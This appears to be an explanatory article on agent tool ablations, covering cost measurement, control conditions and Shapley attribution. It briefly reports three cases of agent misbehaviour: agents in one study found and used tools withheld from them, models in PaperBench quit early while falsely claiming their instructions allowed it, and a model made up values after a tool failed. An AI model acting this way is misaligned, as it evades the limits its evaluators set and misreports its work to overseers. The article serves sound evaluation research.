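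The 93 computation tasks, which covered nine areas including data science, algorithms and numerical methods, used a different kind of grader. Each task had a hidden program that scored the file the agent produced, regardless of which tools the agent had used. Before a run, the scaffold searched the agent's folder for the grader and the reference answer and canceled the run if it found either. The researchers also checked that each grader gave full marks to its reference answer.

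### Measuring cost

The cost of an agent run doesn't depend only on how many tokens it uses. Providers often cache (store) the beginning of a prompt and charge less when the same text appears again. Whether the text is already cached can depend on what else the evaluator has run recently, so two identical runs may cost different amounts.

Suppose that the instructions and tool definitions take up 15,000 tokens, and that input costs $3 per million tokens normally but $0.30 when cached. Sending them once costs 4.5 cents without the cache and about half a cent with it. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the median saving for Claude Code on the computation tasks was only 2.3 cents, so a difference in caching could easily hide it.

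The researchers found no documented way to turn caching off, so they adjusted the costs afterwards. For each arm, they found the median number of cached tokens in the first request. If a run had fewer than this, they calculated its cost as if it had the median. Since each arm had its own median, the adjustment didn't erase any real saving from a shorter set of tool definitions.

They then recalculated the costs with every token at full price. The two significant savings only fell from 24.6% to 24.4% and from 19.9% to 17.8%, so caching is unlikely to explain them.

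### Comparing the arms

Yang and colleagues planned 3,474 runs, with two agents each attempting 193 tasks three times in each of three arms. The three repeats of a task aren't independent tests of the toolset, because an easy task tends to be easy every time, so they averaged each task's repeats before comparing the arms.

For example, if an agent passes a task in two of three runs with its default tools and in every run with the shell, the difference for that task is 1 − 2/3, or about +0.33. Averaging these differences over all tasks gives the change in the pass rate. The same method works for cost.

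The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether a difference was significant. It ranks the tasks by the size of their differences, ignoring direction, then compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones. The test suits cost data because a few extremely expensive runs can dominate an average but affect the ranks much less. Pairing results from the same task also made the test more sensitive. Costs varied so much between tasks that several results were significant only with this pairing.

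Fan and colleagues ran each task once per arm and compared success rates with an exact McNemar test, the same calculation from discordant tasks that gave the p-values for Iskandar's ablation. The test works well for a single pass or fail per task, but it can't use the information from repeated runs.

### Results

The table compares the code-execution arm with the cheaper of the other two arms, which was the shell arm for the computation tasks and the default arm for the bug fixes.

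| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate (points) | Change in cost | p-value for cost | Tasks that became cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 | −24.6% | < 0.001 | 85 of 93 |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 | −6.7% | 0.25 | 48 of 93 |
| Bug fixes | Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4% | 0.12 | 44 of 100 |
| Bug fixes | Codex | +0.3 | −19.9% | < 0.001 | 76 of 100 |

None of the differences in pass rate was significant. Two of the four changes in cost were significant, and both were savings. The other two could be due to chance.

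Choosing the cheaper comparison arm after seeing the results shouldn't have exaggerated the code-execution arm's savings, because it set a lower cost to beat. But it means the table doesn't show the effect of removing tools alone. For Codex on the bug fixes, removing tools alone raised cost by a significant 4.8%, so the saving came from the replacement tool rather than from having fewer tools.

The tools may have made a difference even though the pass rates were similar. For Claude Code on the bug fixes, the p-value implies a rough 95% interval of −6 to +3 percentage points for the difference in pass rate. This rules out a very large effect but not a smaller one that an evaluator might care about.

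The results on individual tasks also suggest that the tools mattered little. Each agent attempted each task nine times, three times in each arm. For Claude Code on the bug fixes, all nine attempts had the same result on 74% of tasks. The majority result differed between arms on only nine of the 100 tasks, and all the passes came from a single arm on just one of those nine. The other eight were probably just hard enough for the agent to pass only some of the time.

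### Why the costs changed

Codex cost less on the bug fixes with code execution than with its default tools, though it called the model about as often, averaging 18.0 calls per run versus 18.2. One difference Yang and colleagues found was that a single script could replace several tool calls, and the average number of tool calls fell from 22.9 to 17.1. In one task, the default agent made three separate lookups, while the agent with code execution put all three in one script.

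The agent also received fewer extremely long outputs. The 99th-percentile output length fell from 40,154 characters to 16,736, although the typical output was about as long as before. In one example, the default agent's broad search matched a lot of irrelevant data and hit the maximum output length, while the agent with code execution used a narrower search and received 1,514 characters. Since the model rereads outputs at later steps, avoiding a few long ones could greatly reduce how much it has to read.

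On the bug fixes, by contrast, Claude Code wrote 39.9% more output tokens with code execution, an increase much too large to be due to chance. The researchers think the agent wrote more because it had to write a Python script for every edit, whereas its usual editing tool only needs the old and new text. As evidence, they split the tasks in half by edit size. The agent wrote about 6,400 extra tokens per task in the half with larger edits, compared with about 2,650 in the other half.

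They attribute much of the 14.4% increase in cost to failed runs. On the 49 tasks that every arm usually passed, code execution raised cost by only 4.1%, even though the agent still wrote 44.2% more output. The extra output therefore seems real. The explanation for the higher total cost is less certain, and the increase wasn't significant, so it may be noise.

### How far the results apply

The experiment covered only one model in each of two agents. Yang and colleagues expect the causes of the cost differences to vary by agent, because those causes involve details such as how Codex limits its outputs. They wrote the computation tasks themselves, mostly around data analysis in Python, and other researchers haven't yet validated the tasks. The bug fixes came from only eight software projects, and none of the tasks were very long.

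The researchers think the similar pass rates are more likely to carry over to other agents. This is plausible for strong models with overlapping tools, but it isn't a general rule, since two of Fan and colleagues' four models did much worse on SWE-Bench Verified when they had only the shell.

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) provides some support from more repeats. It tested three models with six toolsets that offered similar abilities in different forms. Each model attempted 65 software issues ten times with each toolset, 11,700 runs in total. The share of issues solved was similar across toolsets, but writing Python instead of making ordinary tool calls cut steps by up to 41.6% and token use by up to 56.3%.

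### Separate verdicts on score and cost

An evaluator should report the effect on the score and the effect on cost separately, since one can't be inferred from the other. Fan and colleagues' results include all four combinations:

| Model and benchmark | Change in success rate (points) | Cost per task, all tools | Cost per task, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 550B, SWE-Bench Verified | +3.6 | $2.33 | $1.11 |
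| Mistral, SWE-Bench Verified | −23.2 | $3.14 | $1.72 |
| Mistral, Terminal-Bench | +6.7 | $2.22 | $2.75 |
| Nemotron-3 120B, Terminal-Bench | −4.5 | $0.28 | $0.41 |

The two changes in success rate on Terminal-Bench weren't significant. On SWE-Bench, removing the tools roughly halved the cost for both models, but one solved more issues and the other solved far fewer.

A low cost can be a sign of failure, because an agent that gives up early costs less to run. When Mistral had only the shell, 32.8% of its SWE-Bench runs ended without editing a file, compared with 1.2% when it had all the tools.

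Combining cost and the number of issues solved into a cost per solved issue would hide the drop in issues solved. Without the tools, Mistral's cost per solved issue falls from about $4.58 to $3.79, which looks like an improvement, but the agent solves 227 issues instead of 343. A company with a fixed budget might accept that trade, but a safety evaluator trying to find out what the model can do should not.

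Yang and colleagues found that costs changed while pass rates stayed similar, but they limited only running time, so this result may not hold under a tight token limit.

Reliability can also change without showing up in the average pass rate. Xu and colleagues compared a plain shell with a shell plus simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files. For Qwen3Coder-30B, the chance of solving an issue in all nine of nine attempts was 9.4% with the extra tools and 2.0% without them. An evaluator who ran each task once could easily conclude that removing those tools was harmless.

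## Control conditions that show where the loss comes from

Removing a tool shows only its net effect. If an agent solves more tasks without its search tool, the tool's definition may have distracted it, the calls may have interrupted its reasoning, or the search results may have been poor. Evaluators can separate these causes by adding test conditions between "no tool" and "working tool" that each restore one part of the tool.

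*Are Tools All We Need?*, from May 2026, does this with small models and short problems. It uses the term "tool-use tax" for the accuracy a model loses because of the tool-calling procedure itself. Other researchers use similar terms for overhead rather than lost accuracy. Yang and colleagues, in their comparison of Claude Code and Codex, mean the overhead of keeping tool definitions in the prompt. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) uses its term for the extra tokens and steps that tools can add for web-browsing agents.

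### From no tools to a working tool

The experiment used 500 math word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 357 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine facts from several passages. Each question appeared in its original form and in four versions with distractors, which are extra sentences that are on topic but don't help. In one problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. One of the distractors is about Ethan, who sold clips in a different region. Others add background, rumors about Natalia's sales, or paraphrases of the facts.

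The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) and Qwen3-32B (32 billion parameters). They had a calculator for the math problems. For HotpotQA, they could search and read the supplied sentences, compare values and calculate.

The main comparison has four conditions. One of them uses a no-op tool, a stand-in that the model can call like the real tool but that returns nothing useful. These are Qwen3-4B's results on the math problems, averaged over all five versions:

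| Condition | What the model has | Accuracy | Change from the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | A prompt to reason step by step | 85.44% | |
| Function-call formatting | A prompt in the style used for tool calls, but no tool | 84.84% | −0.60 |
| No-op tool | A calculator that returns nothing useful | 30.64% | −54.20 |
| Working tool | A real calculator | 52.08% | +21.44 |

The three changes add up to the net gap:

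accuracy with the working tool − accuracy without tools = formatting cost + protocol cost + execution gain

For Qwen3-4B, the total change was −0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36 points. The calculator's results added 21.44 points, but the model lost 54.20 points when it had to work through tool calls.

The equation holds for any numbers because the two middle conditions cancel out, so it doesn't show whether the three names are accurate. "Protocol cost", for example, is accurate only if the no-op condition adds the tool-calling procedure and nothing else.

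The same breakdown for every model, in percentage points:

| Tasks | Model | Formatting cost | Protocol cost | Execution gain | Net gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Qwen3-4B | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | −33.36 |
| Math | Qwen3-32B | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | −15.64 |
| Math | GPT-4.1-mini | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | −14.12 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | −3.87 | −14.23 | +15.63 | −2.47 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-32B | −0.17 | −1.91 | +0.96 | −1.12 |
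| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1-mini | −1.40 | −0.78 | +1.57 | −0.62 |

All three models did much worse on the math problems when they had the calculator, but the gaps on HotpotQA were small. The researchers suggest that one wrong step makes the answer to a math problem wrong, while a model can still answer a factual question from partial evidence or memory.

A small net gap can hide large opposing effects. On HotpotQA, the protocol lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 14.23 points, while the tools' results raised it by 15.63. An evaluator who only removed the tools would see a difference of 2.47 points and might conclude that the tools hardly mattered.

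On the math problems in *Are Tools All We Need?*, the calculator lowered all three models' scores more on the original questions than on the versions with distractors. Qwen3-4B did 39.8 points worse with the calculator on the original questions, compared with an average of 31.8 points worse on the versions with distractors. The paper presents the losses as something that happens when the input contains distractors, but these results don't support that for math problems.

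### Perfect output, clean evidence and a single turn

Three more conditions start from the working tool and change one thing each. Two of them are oracle conditions, which give the agent something perfect in place of what it would normally have. In one, the tool returns the correct final answer. In the other, the model sees the evidence without distractors. The third condition limits the agent to one turn of tool use, although it can make several calls in that turn. The table shows accuracy on the math problems:

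| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working tool | 52.08% | 75.76% | 76.60% |
| Tool returns the final answer | 89.20% | 93.40% | 82.24% |
| No distractors | 52.48% | 79.72% | 76.00% |
| One turn | 47.72% | 75.88% | 72.88% |

Removing the distractors made little difference, which is more evidence that they weren't the main problem. Limiting the agent to one turn made little difference either, so most of the loss doesn't come from long exchanges with the tool.

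In the final-answer condition, the oracle calculator returned the answer to the whole problem whatever the model asked for. If the model asked for 48 ÷ 2, it got 72, the total number of clips. This removed the need to plan the calculation as well as to do it, so the large gains in this condition don't establish the researchers' conclusion that computation is the bottleneck. An oracle that correctly answered only what the model asked would have been the same as a real calculator, which already does arithmetic correctly.

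The condition still suggests that the models tend to submit whatever the calculator returns. With the real calculator, Qwen3-4B averaged only 1.41 calls per problem, and the researchers classified 58.4% of its failures as having too few successful tool steps. For example, a model that calculates 48 ÷ 2 and stops will answer 24, even if the problem needs another step.

GPT-4.1-mini got almost 18% of the problems wrong even when the tool gave it the answer. Perhaps it sometimes treated the answer as an intermediate result and kept calculating. It did worst on the versions with paraphrased facts, where it also made the most tool calls.

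### Overlap with what the model can do alone

A working tool adds 21 points, but the agent still does worse than a model with no tools. The researchers attribute this to capability overlap, meaning that the tool mostly helps with questions the model can already answer.

To measure this, they took the questions that the model answered correctly with the working tool but not with the no-op tool. These are the questions that the tool appears to rescue. The overlap is the share of them that the model also answered correctly without any tools. The last column is not part of the measure, but it is useful for comparison:

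| Tasks | Model | Apparently rescued | Also solved without tools | Overlap | No-tool accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Qwen3-4B | 673 | 603 | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| Math | Qwen3-32B | 669 | 629 | 94.0% | 91.4% |
| Math | GPT-4.1-mini | 780 | 744 | 95.4% | 90.7% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | 332 | 292 | 88.0% | 74.8% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-32B | 58 | 39 | 67.2% | 84.2% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 57 | 32 | 56.1% | 87.1% |

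If a tool rescued questions at random, the overlap would be about the same as the model's accuracy without tools. The math overlaps are only slightly higher, so they mostly reflect the models' ability to solve nearly all the problems alone. On HotpotQA, the overlap for the two stronger models is well below their no-tool accuracy. Their tools seem to have helped more with questions they found hard, but the evidence is limited because each model had fewer than 60 rescued questions.

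The measure also depends on the no-op tool. If the empty calculator misled the model into a wrong answer, the question counts as rescued even when the real calculator merely avoids that mistake. Comparing the working tool directly with no tools avoids this problem. The published failure rates imply that, across the 2,500 versions of the math problems, Qwen3-4B gained 117 correct answers with the calculator and lost 951. For GPT-4.1-mini on HotpotQA, the tools gained 79 answers and lost 90 out of 1,785. That net loss of 0.62 points is the small difference between many gains and losses, some of which could be chance.

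*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar overlap in two models trained to write code that edits images or calculates. Of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solvable without them, and for Thyme the figure was 96.0%. In one example, an agent answering a question about a glove wrote code that only reloaded the original picture.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the ones in the table, because Guo and colleagues counted every problem solved with tools, not only those that appeared to need them. They also counted a problem as solvable without tools if either the same model could solve it when told not to write code or a separate model trained without tools could.

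In both studies, one lucky answer can also put a question in the wrong group. *R²* (2026) reduces this risk by running each question five times with tools and five times without. It calls a tool harmful for a question if the model is right at least four times without it and at most twice with it. If the model is right at least four times in each condition, the question is independent of the tool.

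However, *R²* counts a tool as harmful only if the model called it in at least three of the five runs. An evaluator who is worried that a tool does harm just by being available should drop that requirement, since it would exclude models that refuse easy questions without calling the tool.

### Whether an empty tool is a fair control

The calculator prompt in *Are Tools All We Need?* tells the model to use the tool for all arithmetic and not to compute in its head. If the calculator returns nothing useful, a model that follows these instructions cannot finish the task. The no-op condition may therefore measure the harm from a broken tool as well as any performance lost by making tool calls.

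Any such harm makes the protocol cost look larger and inflates the execution gain by the same amount. Suppose the broken calculator itself cost Qwen3-4B *h* points:

protocol cost = −54.20 + *h*

execution gain = 21.44 − *h*

If *h* were 20, the protocol would lower the score by 34.20 points and the calculator's results would raise it by only 1.44. If *h* were 54.20, making tool calls would have no effect on the score, and the real calculator's results would lower it by 32.76 points. The experiment's results are consistent with both cases. The two effects add up to −32.76 points either way, because that total doesn't depend on the no-op tool.

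Other studies suggest that *h* could be large. In *Tools Fail* (2024), a calculator that returned wrong answers reduced accuracy by up to 47% relative to the best result without tools. Yang, Song and colleagues had models look up a fact with one tool and use it in a calculation with another. Average accuracy was over 98% when both tools returned correct results and between 19.8% and 26.2% when both returned false ones. An empty result is probably less misleading than a false one, but neither is a neutral substitute for a working tool.

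Still, the broken calculator can't explain the whole loss. Of Qwen3-4B's 1,198 failures with the real calculator, about 700 (58.7%) were on problems that it also failed with the no-op calculator but had solved without tools and with function-call formatting. Something about the tool condition therefore hurt the model even when the tool worked.

The cause may be the prompt rather than the calls. Without tools, the model had to write out its calculation before giving an answer. With the calculator, its final response had to give the answer first and a brief explanation afterwards. The model may have done worse because it reasoned less. To test this, an evaluator could add the instruction to reason first to the calculator prompt. (The researchers recovered part of the loss with a gate that makes the agent continue when it seems to be stopping too early, which also fits this explanation.)

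The output of an empty tool also matters. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for details such as a bank balance, which it could get only from a tool that always failed. When the output was marked as an error, the model never made up a value or gave a false reason for not answering. When the output was marked as successful but contained no usable value, it did so in 8.1% of cases for an empty result and in 45.3%, the highest rate, when "[REDACTED]" replaced the value.

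The calculator experiment is different because the model can do the arithmetic itself. But Sethi and colleagues' results show that "returns nothing useful" is too vague to describe a control. An evaluator should report the tool's exact output, including whether it was marked as a success or an error.

Some no-op tools return output that leaves the model no worse off. In *Reasoning with Image Generation*, Singhi, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a tool that redraws an image to make a question easier, for example by turning a dashed line into a solid one. Their no-op version returned the original image unchanged, and the model kept the same prompt, tool definitions and other image tools.

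Performance was worse with the no-op tool on all six tasks. Accuracy fell from 89.0% to 77.5% at tracing paths and from 42.3% to 36.5% at finding the missing piece of a puzzle, though the puzzle result is quite uncertain. These results are better evidence for the value of a tool's output than the calculator experiment is.

One of the six results depends on how many images the tool generated per request. On questions about the layout of a room, accuracy was 59.0% with the real tool and 54.5% with the no-op. But for this task, the real tool generated ten images per request and a second model chose the best one. With only one image per request, accuracy was 51.0%, below the no-op, so a single generated image may have been counterproductive. When the researchers checked 120 images across all the tasks, a quarter didn't correctly show what the agent had requested. The agent answered correctly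 43% of the time with these images and 87% of the time with accurate ones.

Guo and colleagues edited recorded runs instead of running a live no-op tool. They kept the model's tool call, blanked out the result, and had the model give its final answer. Blanking the result lowered DeepEyesV2's accuracy by one point on a chart-question benchmark and by about four points on one of the math benchmarks. The method takes little compute and keeps the tool call the same in both arms, but it can't show how the agent would have behaved over the rest of a long task if the tool had kept returning nothing.

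A tool that returns no information can help performance. Anthropic introduced a "think" tool for Claude in 2025 that only adds the model's thought to the log. Willison (2025) notes in *The "think" tool* that it "does nothing at all". The Decoder reports that, on simulated airline customer service, Claude did 54% better than the baseline with this tool and an optimized prompt. The gain on SWE-bench was 1.6%. The prompt probably accounts for some of the airline result, but a tool call can give the model a chance to reason before it acts. If a no-op tool used as a control has this effect, the loss from the tool-calling protocol will look smaller than it is.

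### Controls for a long-running agent

The calculator results are weak evidence about modern agents. The models were small, the problems were short, and the agents averaged 1 to 1.5 calls per problem. A coding agent may make dozens of calls, and it needs tools to get information it can't work out alone, such as the contents of a file.

Overlap can be close to zero in this kind of work. *SimuVerity* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on building engineering models in Simulink. When the agent could not run simulations, its score fell from 78.46 to 7.88, although it could still build, inspect and compile the models. The researchers had chosen ten tasks on which the agent did well with all its tools, so the drop on a typical task may be smaller.

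The same approach still works for a long-running agent if the evaluator chooses each control to answer a particular question:

| Control | What the agent gets | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully removed | No definition and no way to call the tool | Working tool | The net effect of the tool |
| Definition only | The definition in the prompt, with calls turned off | Fully removed | The effect of the text alone |
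| Callable but empty | A tool that accepts calls but returns nothing useful | Definition only | The effect of making calls, plus any harm or benefit from the empty output |
| Callable with perfect output | The best possible result for each call | Working tool | How much a better version of the tool could add |

Comparing the empty tool with the working one gives the value of the real output, but this has the same weakness as the execution gain for the calculator. Using two different empty outputs can show how serious the weakness is. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with a documentation search under these conditions:

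| Condition | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Fully removed | 64 |
| Definition only | 63 |
| Empty, returns "no results" | 48 |
| Empty, returns an error saying that search is unavailable | 60 |
| Working search | 60 |
| Perfect search | 70 |

The search tool loses a net 4 tasks, 1 of them because of its definition. With the "no results" version as the control, making calls loses 15 tasks and the real results recover 12. With the error version, making calls loses 3 and the real results recover none. The evaluator can't tell which split is right, but can conclude that a tool returning "no results" does a lot of damage. The perfect search also shows that a better search tool could beat having none.

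Full removal fails as a control if the agent can get the tool back. *Kepler* (2026), a study of agents playing the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, tried to compare agents with and without a set of special tools. The tools were still on the computer's disk, and all six agents meant to work without them found them. Three copied the tools, and the others wrote programs to run them. The researchers withdrew their published claim that the tools made almost no difference. They recommend blocking access to the files and testing that the block works.

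The definition-only control, like any other way of blocking calls, can waste steps. It also tests a narrower question than Paturi and colleagues' experiment, in which the models could call the unneeded tool. An evaluator can test the wording of a definition by leaving the tool working and changing only its description. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) took a similar approach when it compared ways of specifying the same tools.

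An empty output can differ from a real one in its length and layout as well as its content. *Agent Harness Awareness* (2026) tested whether agents choose better between two equivalent tools when they receive status information about them. One control group received a report with the same structure but with the relevant values neutralized. An evaluator could do the same with a search tool by returning real-looking results on an unrelated subject. (This may mislead the agent, so it should be an additional arm rather than the only one.)

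The empty control works best for tools that only provide information. An editing tool that reports success without changing the file would mislead the agent, and the agent couldn't complete the task if it had no other way to edit. An explicit error is a fairer control for tools that change things.

Perfect output is often hard to define. For a log search, it is the few lines that show the bug, but a shell command that the agent shouldn't have run has no perfect output. Returning the task's solution, as the oracle calculator did, tests whether the agent can recognize and use an answer, not how good the tool could be.

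Giving agents perfect data can also change other conditions. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) had agents analyze clean reference data instead of their own measurements. The agents also skipped the measurement session, so they started the analysis without a long record of earlier work. Any improvement could have come from the better data or the shorter record. Running the full session and then replacing the data before the analysis would separate the two effects.

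An evaluator can also split the effect of a toolset by adding tools in stages. *AgentHop* (2026) tested models on questions that require following citations between scientific papers. GPT-5.3 Codex answered 48.6% correctly with no tools, 79.3% with every tool except keyword search, and 82.5% with search added. The researchers call keyword search dispensable, which may be true for an agent that can follow references. But the 3.2-point gain from search depends on the order in which they added the tools. Search might have added much more if it had been the agent's only way to find papers.

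In all of these arms, the evaluator should record whether the agent called the tool. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a run in which the agent never calls a search tool can't show whether the search results help. Such a run can still show whether the tool's definition does harm. The same source also recommends recording whether the agent without the tool could reach it another way, and whether both arms received the same task information.

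## Other things that change when a tool is removed

Removing a tool can change an agent's score for reasons that have little to do with the tool. The evaluator may rewrite the prompt at the same time, the agent may do the same work with another tool, or the agent may have more context space and time for the rest of the task. The evaluator can then measure the change in score accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion about the tool.

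### Changing the prompts at the same time

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) removed a tool and rewrote the prompts at the same time. In this benchmark, agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and their score is a weighted share of the requirements they meet. In the standard setup, called BasicAgent, an agent could work for up to 12 hours or end the task sooner by calling a tool. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early. The models often justified this by claiming that their instructions asked for only a partial reproduction.

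The researchers then built IterativeAgent, which had no tool for ending the task. It also had a different system prompt, and every request included an instruction to take only the next step.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | +11.2 |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | +5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | −4.9 |

Claude was well ahead of o1 in one setup and well behind it in the other, and it's impossible to tell from the scores whether the missing tool or the new prompts caused the reversal. These models are old now, but this design problem is still common.

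Starace and colleagues think the prompts hurt Claude because they suit OpenAI's o-series models better. They suspect Claude would have beaten o1 if their only change had been to stop BasicAgent from ending early, but they did not test this. It is plausible, since Claude rarely stopped early and removing the tool would have affected it little. For the OpenAI models, the two changes overlap, because the researchers found that the next-step instruction also made models much less likely to finish early. The prompts might therefore have produced much of the gain even with the tool still available.

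A two-by-two design would separate the causes by testing both toolsets with both sets of prompts. For Claude, only two of the four scores exist:

| | Original prompts | Next-step prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **Can end the task early** | 21.0% | *x* (not tested) |
| **Can't end the task early** | *y* (not tested) | 16.1% |

The total change splits into two parts:

16.1 − 21.0 = (*y* − 21.0) + (16.1 − *y*)

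The first part is the effect of removing the tool, and the second is the effect of the prompts. The published scores fit more than one value of *y*. If *y* were 25, removing the tool would have raised the score by 4 points and the prompts would have lowered it by 8.9. If *y* were 15, removing the tool would have lowered the score by 6 points and the prompts would have raised it by 1.1.

If the evaluator also knows *x*, they can compare *y* − 21.0 with 16.1 − *x* to check whether removing the tool has the same effect under both sets of prompts. If the two differences are far apart, the evaluator should report a separate effect for each set of prompts.

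Cost is one reason to skip such a design. Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour o1 attempt with IterativeAgent cost $400 per paper. At three attempts per paper, the two missing conditions could have cost $48,000 for o1 alone, not counting grading. It would be cheaper to test all four conditions on a few of the papers, or to test only *y*, which is enough to show what removal does under the original prompts.

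Comparing each part of the score separately also helps. With IterativeAgent, the share of code-writing requirements o1 met rose from 19.5% to 43.3%, but the share for running the code successfully did not improve, going from 5.7% to 4.5%.

Claude's result shows why the design should include more than one model, and newer experiments with whole scaffolds support this. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tested three models in each of six scaffolds and found that a model's typical failures can vary a lot with the scaffold. Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds for *What Does a Harness Buy?*. One scaffold, OpenCode, trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another, although most of the differences they found were no larger than those between identical reruns.

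### When another tool does the same job

An agent that loses its file reader can often read files with the shell instead. The experiment then compares the file reader with the shell, and doesn't measure how much the agent gains from being able to read files at all. That comparison is reasonable if the agent will always have a shell.

In this invented example, an agent has two tools, A and B, which can be related in three ways. The first four rows are scores out of 100:

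| | Either tool is enough | The agent needs both | Either is enough, but having both is distracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tool | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Only A | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Only B | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Both tools | 60 | 60 | 56 |
| **Removal effect of A** | **0** | **−20** | **+4** |
| **Shapley value of A** | **+10** | **+10** | **+8** |

Suppose an agent scores 40 with no tools and 60 with tool A, tool B, or both. Removing one tool has no effect, but removing both lowers the score by 20 points. Testing each removal separately would therefore give both tools zero credit. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging a tool's effect over every order of adding the tools. Each tool adds 20 points when added first and nothing when added second, so each gets a value of 10.

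For a toolset of *n* tools, the formula is:

Shapley value of *t* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* plus *t*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other tools, |*S*| is the number of tools in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the expected score with only those tools. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the tools in *S* are added before *t*. A positive Shapley value means that the tool helps on average, unlike a positive removal effect, which means that it hurts.

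The Shapley values of all the tools add up to the total gain from having them, which is 20 points in the first two columns. Removal effects don't add up this way. They sum to zero when either tool is enough, and to −40 when the agent needs both, because removing either one loses the same 20 points.

Shapley values are still a poor guide to which tool to remove. Tool A gets 10 points in both of the first two columns, but removing it is harmless in one and badly hurts performance in the other. In the last column, both tools have positive Shapley values even though removing either one raises the score. The removal effect shows whether a tool is counterproductive in the agent's current toolset. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing credit among tools, or for spotting a tool that looks useless only because another can replace it.

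*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025), by its own account the first work to apply Shapley values to agents, scored parts of agents such as planning and reasoning. Horovicz extended the idea to tools and found that it could identify irrelevant ones. The tool that matched the request, such as a calculator for arithmetic, had an average value of 0.53, compared with 0.07 for four unrelated tools such as a music player. However, the tools had clearly different jobs, so the experiment didn't test what happens when one tool can replace another.

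The best evidence about redundancy comes from experiments on the instructions agents receive. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied "skills", which are documents containing rules, examples and scripts for a kind of task. In a skill for working with spreadsheets, removing either unit of a redundant pair barely affected the score, but removing both clearly lowered it.

Li and colleagues also compared the sum of the units' values with the total benefit of the skill's content. The Shapley values summed to between 0.95 and 1.04 times the total on four benchmarks. The effects of removing units individually summed to 4.43 times the total on one benchmark, and their sum had the wrong sign on the other three. This is weaker evidence against individual removal than it seems, because Shapley values add up to the total by definition and the sums of individual effects were very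 uncertain. In a more practical test, they removed units in order of estimated value. Performance held up slightly better when they ranked the units by Shapley value than by the effect of individual removal.

Agents can be redundant too. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave every agent in a team an identical clone. Removing one agent then revealed almost nothing about its contribution, because its clone did the same work.

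Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, prove a limit on how wrong individual removals can be. Suppose that the effect of one tool never changes by more than β when another tool is added or removed. If an evaluator removes *r* tools together, the sum of their individual removal effects differs from the true joint effect by at most:

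*r*(*r* − 1) ÷ 2 × β

For the redundant pair, β is 20 and *r* is 2, so the limit is 20 points, which equals the error in the example. With seven tools, even a β of 1 point allows an error of up to 21 points. Zhang and colleagues state the result for the probability the model assigns to its own answer, but the algebra also works for scores.

Zhang and colleagues use individual removals anyway because they take little compute. Their method holds the agent's recorded answer fixed and calculates how much the model's probability of giving that answer falls when a tool's output is removed. It then keeps only the highest-ranked tools. On a benchmark with 7 useful tools and 8 distractors, all eight small open models did better with the reduced toolset than with all 15 tools, by 3.8 to 25.0 percentage points. The probability changes don't show what the agent would have done without the tool, so the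 evidence for the improvement comes from testing the smaller toolsets on real tasks.

Asking a language model to predict the effect of removing a tool isn't a good substitute for removing it and rerunning the evaluation. In *Agents that Matter* (2026), a judge model estimated how well a team would perform without some of its agents, and its estimates were generally too high.

Before removing a tool, an evaluator should list the others that can do the same job. The evaluator can then test removing the tool alone, the substitutes alone, and the whole group. Counting the calls to each substitute also helps, because if shell commands that read files become much more common after the file reader is removed, the agent is probably using them instead.

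### Selecting the runs in which the agent used the tool

Evaluators sometimes compare only the runs that used a tool with runs that didn't have it. They leave out runs in which the agent had the tool but ignored it, because the tool can't have returned bad information in those runs. The agent decides when to use the tool, so the selected runs may be unusual in other ways.

*Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reported that MCP tools lowered accuracy by an average of 9.5%. The study tested six models, including GPT-4, Claude 4 and Llama 4, on 25 datasets. The tools mainly looked up information from sources such as the web, Wikipedia and Stack Overflow.

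The 9.5% is a relative decline, so a score of 80% would fall to about 72%. It averages declines of 1.4% for choosing how a description continues, 10.2% for exam-style reasoning, and 17.0% for writing code, although the published pass rates for code imply a decline closer to 14%. Individual results varied even more. Qwen 2.5's score fell from 79% to 38% on one set of programming problems, while GPT-4's rose from 39% to 65% on a set of math problems.

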